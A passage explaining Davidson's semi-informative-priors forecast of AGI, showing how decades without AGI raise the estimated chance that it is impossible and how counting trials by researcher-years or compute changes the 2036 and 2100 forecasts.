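Davidson then allows for the possibility that AGI is impossible. Suppose its probability was 20% in 1956. If AGI is possible, his model gives an 82% chance of 64 failures in a row. If it is impossible, failure is certain. By 2020 the probability of impossibility should therefore have risen to:

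0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.82) ≈ 23%

With b at 23%, the formula from the start of this section lowers the forecast for 2036 to (1 − 0.23) × 4.2% ≈ 3.2%.

How much b rises depends on how easy AGI seemed at the beginning. With a first-year chance of 1 in 10, the same 64 failures raise b from 20% to 67%. Davidson considers this implausible and takes it as a reason to reject such optimistic starting points.

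Calendar years are a crude measure of effort because the field has grown. In another version, a trial is a 1% increase in the total years researchers have spent on AI. If that total grows by 11% a year, about ten trials take place each year. Davidson sets the chance per trial so that a field growing at a typical 4.3% a year would give the same forecast as the calendar method. AI research has grown faster, which raises his central forecast for 2036 from about 4% to 8%. In a third version, trials are increases in the computation used for the largest training run, and the forecast rises to about 15%. More trials also mean more failures to explain, so b generally rises slightly more than in the calendar version.

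Davidson's central estimate gives AGI an 8% chance by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100, with a starting weight of 10% on impossibility. Most of the 80% chance that AGI does not arrive by 2100 therefore comes from the expectation that it will take a long time. Davidson set the 10% higher than he would have for a barrier in principle alone, to allow for the possibility that AGI consists of so many independent problems that a century of work would almost certainly not solve them all.

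He deliberately left out what AI systems have achieved, along with claims about physical limits and theorems from computer science. Without evidence of progress, b can only rise while AGI fails to appear. In the ten-step example, progress lowers it. A rough way to combine both kinds of evidence is to start with odds of 20 to 80 that a barrier exists, divide by 0.82 for the 64 years without AGI, and multiply by 0.3 for the seven steps passed. This gives b of about 8%. If the barrier could only be at the last step, the multiplication by 0.3 does not apply and b is about 23%.
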